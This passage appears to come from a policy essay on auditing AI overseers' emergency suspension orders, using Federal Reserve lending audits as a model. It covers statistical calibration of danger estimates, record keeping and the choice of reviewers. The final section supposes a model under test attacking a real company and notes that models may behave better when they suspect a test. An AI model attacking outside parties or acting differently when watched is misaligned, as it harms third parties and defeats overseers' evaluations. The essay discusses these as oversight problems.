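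The method has limits. The auditor needs a technical opinion to say that a rival's model was just as dangerous, and that opinion is partly a judgment about the merits. Every advanced model may fail some serious test, in which case the overseer could always find a real danger in the model of a company it disliked, and only the pattern of its choices would reveal its bias. Officials can also avoid recording their motives, and a partisan auditor might decide not to investigate.

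An official might dislike a company and also be right that its model is dangerous, so a finding of pretext should lead to a fresh decision, preferably by a different official, rather than to the immediate release of the model.

### Judging many orders together

Reviewers can check officials' estimates for emergency orders against outcomes, as they can for loans. Suppose an overseer issues 20 orders, each time estimating a 30 percent chance that the model has a dangerous ability. If the estimates are accurate, about six of the models should have it. If none does, and the cases are unrelated, the chance of that result is:

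0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08 percent

That would be strong evidence that officials were overestimating the danger. Two or fewer dangerous models would also be suspicious, since the chance of that is 3.5 percent. If 12 or more of the 20 models had the ability, a result with about a 0.5 percent chance, officials were probably underestimating the danger and may have left other dangerous models alone.

An expert panel could do this without deciding any of the 20 cases again. It would need the officials' estimates and some later finding about each model.

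The result becomes much weaker under realistic conditions.

| Situation | Chance that no model has the ability, if the 30 percent estimates are accurate |
|---|---|
| 20 unrelated orders | 0.08% |
| 5 unrelated orders | 17% |
| 20 unrelated orders, but experts settle the facts in only 6 | 12% (for those 6) |
| 20 orders in four groups of five, each group sharing one answer | 24% |
| 20 orders that all share one answer | 70% |

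An overseer would need to issue at least nine unrelated orders before finding no dangerous models among them would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. It might not issue that many in a decade. The orders are also likely to be related, because companies build new models from old ones and evaluators reuse tests. One badly graded test could lead to five mistaken orders in a month.

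A company has a strong reason to prove that its model was safe and little reason to prove that it was dangerous. If the panel counts only the cases in which somebody established the facts, it will probably find too high a share of harmless models and conclude that officials were too nervous.

The test also works badly for the most frightening dangers, because officials may be right to suspend a model over even a 5 percent chance of something terrible. If the 5 percent estimates are accurate, there is a 36 percent chance that 20 unrelated orders involve no dangerous model. It would take 59 such orders for that chance to fall below 5 percent.

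Officials who tried to protect themselves by writing down low estimates every time would have to explain why such a small chance was enough to justify acting. An estimate of 5 percent would not have justified the 14-day suspension, which needed at least 14 percent. An honest estimate is probably the safest one to write if the same file has to contain the reasons for acting.

The panel should see the overseer's estimates for models that the overseer considered suspending but left alone. Without them, the panel could never tell whether the overseer chose cases better than chance. They would also add cases to a very small sample.

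### How AI orders differ from emergency loans

The Fed's lending leaves a loan book that GAO can check, but an AI overseer's emergency order leaves nothing comparable. The closest thing is evidence about the model, which is available only if somebody keeps it.

An AI auditor may be better off in one way, though, because technical experts can rerun a test on the same model to find out whether it really had the ability, while nobody can rerun September 2008 without the loan to AIG. The July FRONTIER text would make verification organizations and the largest developers keep their full assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years. Those records may not be enough to repeat a test, so Congress would do well to make the organizations and developers also keep a copy of the model, with the software and settings the evaluators used.

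The Fed can withhold borrowers' names for a while, but when an AI overseer suspends a popular model, millions of users know at once which company is involved. The evidence is what has to stay secret, since a published account of how a model helps with a weapon could be dangerous. So the public may never see the most important part of the file and has to trust the people who do.

Few companies would receive these orders. Most of the FRONTIER Act's assessment rules apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, and probably only a handful qualify. The Fed lent to hundreds of institutions, so GAO could look for patterns in how it treated them. With so few companies and orders to compare, an auditor of the AI overseer may not be able to tell unequal treatment from chance.

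The hardest problem may be finding reviewers. People who understand dangerous abilities in advanced models mostly work for the companies, the government bodies that test models, or evaluators who depend on the companies' cooperation. Under Anthropic's draft bill, AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The specialist best able to judge the Friday test might be a colleague of its designer or hope to work for the suspended company.

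Sweden deals with a smaller version of this problem by hiring foreign experts to evaluate its central bank. Governments could do the same with AI, for example by asking British or Canadian specialists to review an American overseer's emergency orders. They would have to agree on how to share secret evidence, and foreign specialists may still want jobs at the same few American companies. Even so, this seems better than relying on a small group of Americans who all know each other.

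The best timing for a review also differs. A five-year delay may suit interest-rate decisions, but five years after an AI order the model would be obsolete, and companies might already be deleting the records. An auditor could start on the legal and procedural questions as soon as an order ended. Every year or two, an expert panel could review all the orders together and consider whether they had been right, so that no single company or politician chose the subject.

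### An overseer that investigates itself

An overseer may also have to investigate its own mistake. For example, while testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, its staff might wrongly leave the test computer connected to the internet, and the model might attack a real company.

The overseer's own researchers could replay the test, changing one detail at a time, to find out why the model did this. For example, they might tell the model that the company is real and see whether it still attacks.

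Replays like these could teach a reviewer a lot, but they could mislead if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. A reviewer who finds the model harmless a year later may then be wrong, and the overseer's original evidence could have been sounder than the evidence from the replay.

The replays also cannot show why the computer was connected to the internet. Someone would have to ask ordinary questions about controls: who approved the setup, whether anyone was watching the model's traffic, and how quickly staff noticed the attack. The overseer would not be a neutral investigator, because it has an obvious interest in the answers. Neither would the model's developer, which would probably prefer to blame the test.

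An overseer that investigated its own mistake and published the results would deserve some credit, as the Fed does for finding the faults in its pandemic lending controls. GAO could then check whether the overseer had fixed the problem, as it did with the Reserve Banks, without having to decide whether the test was worth running.
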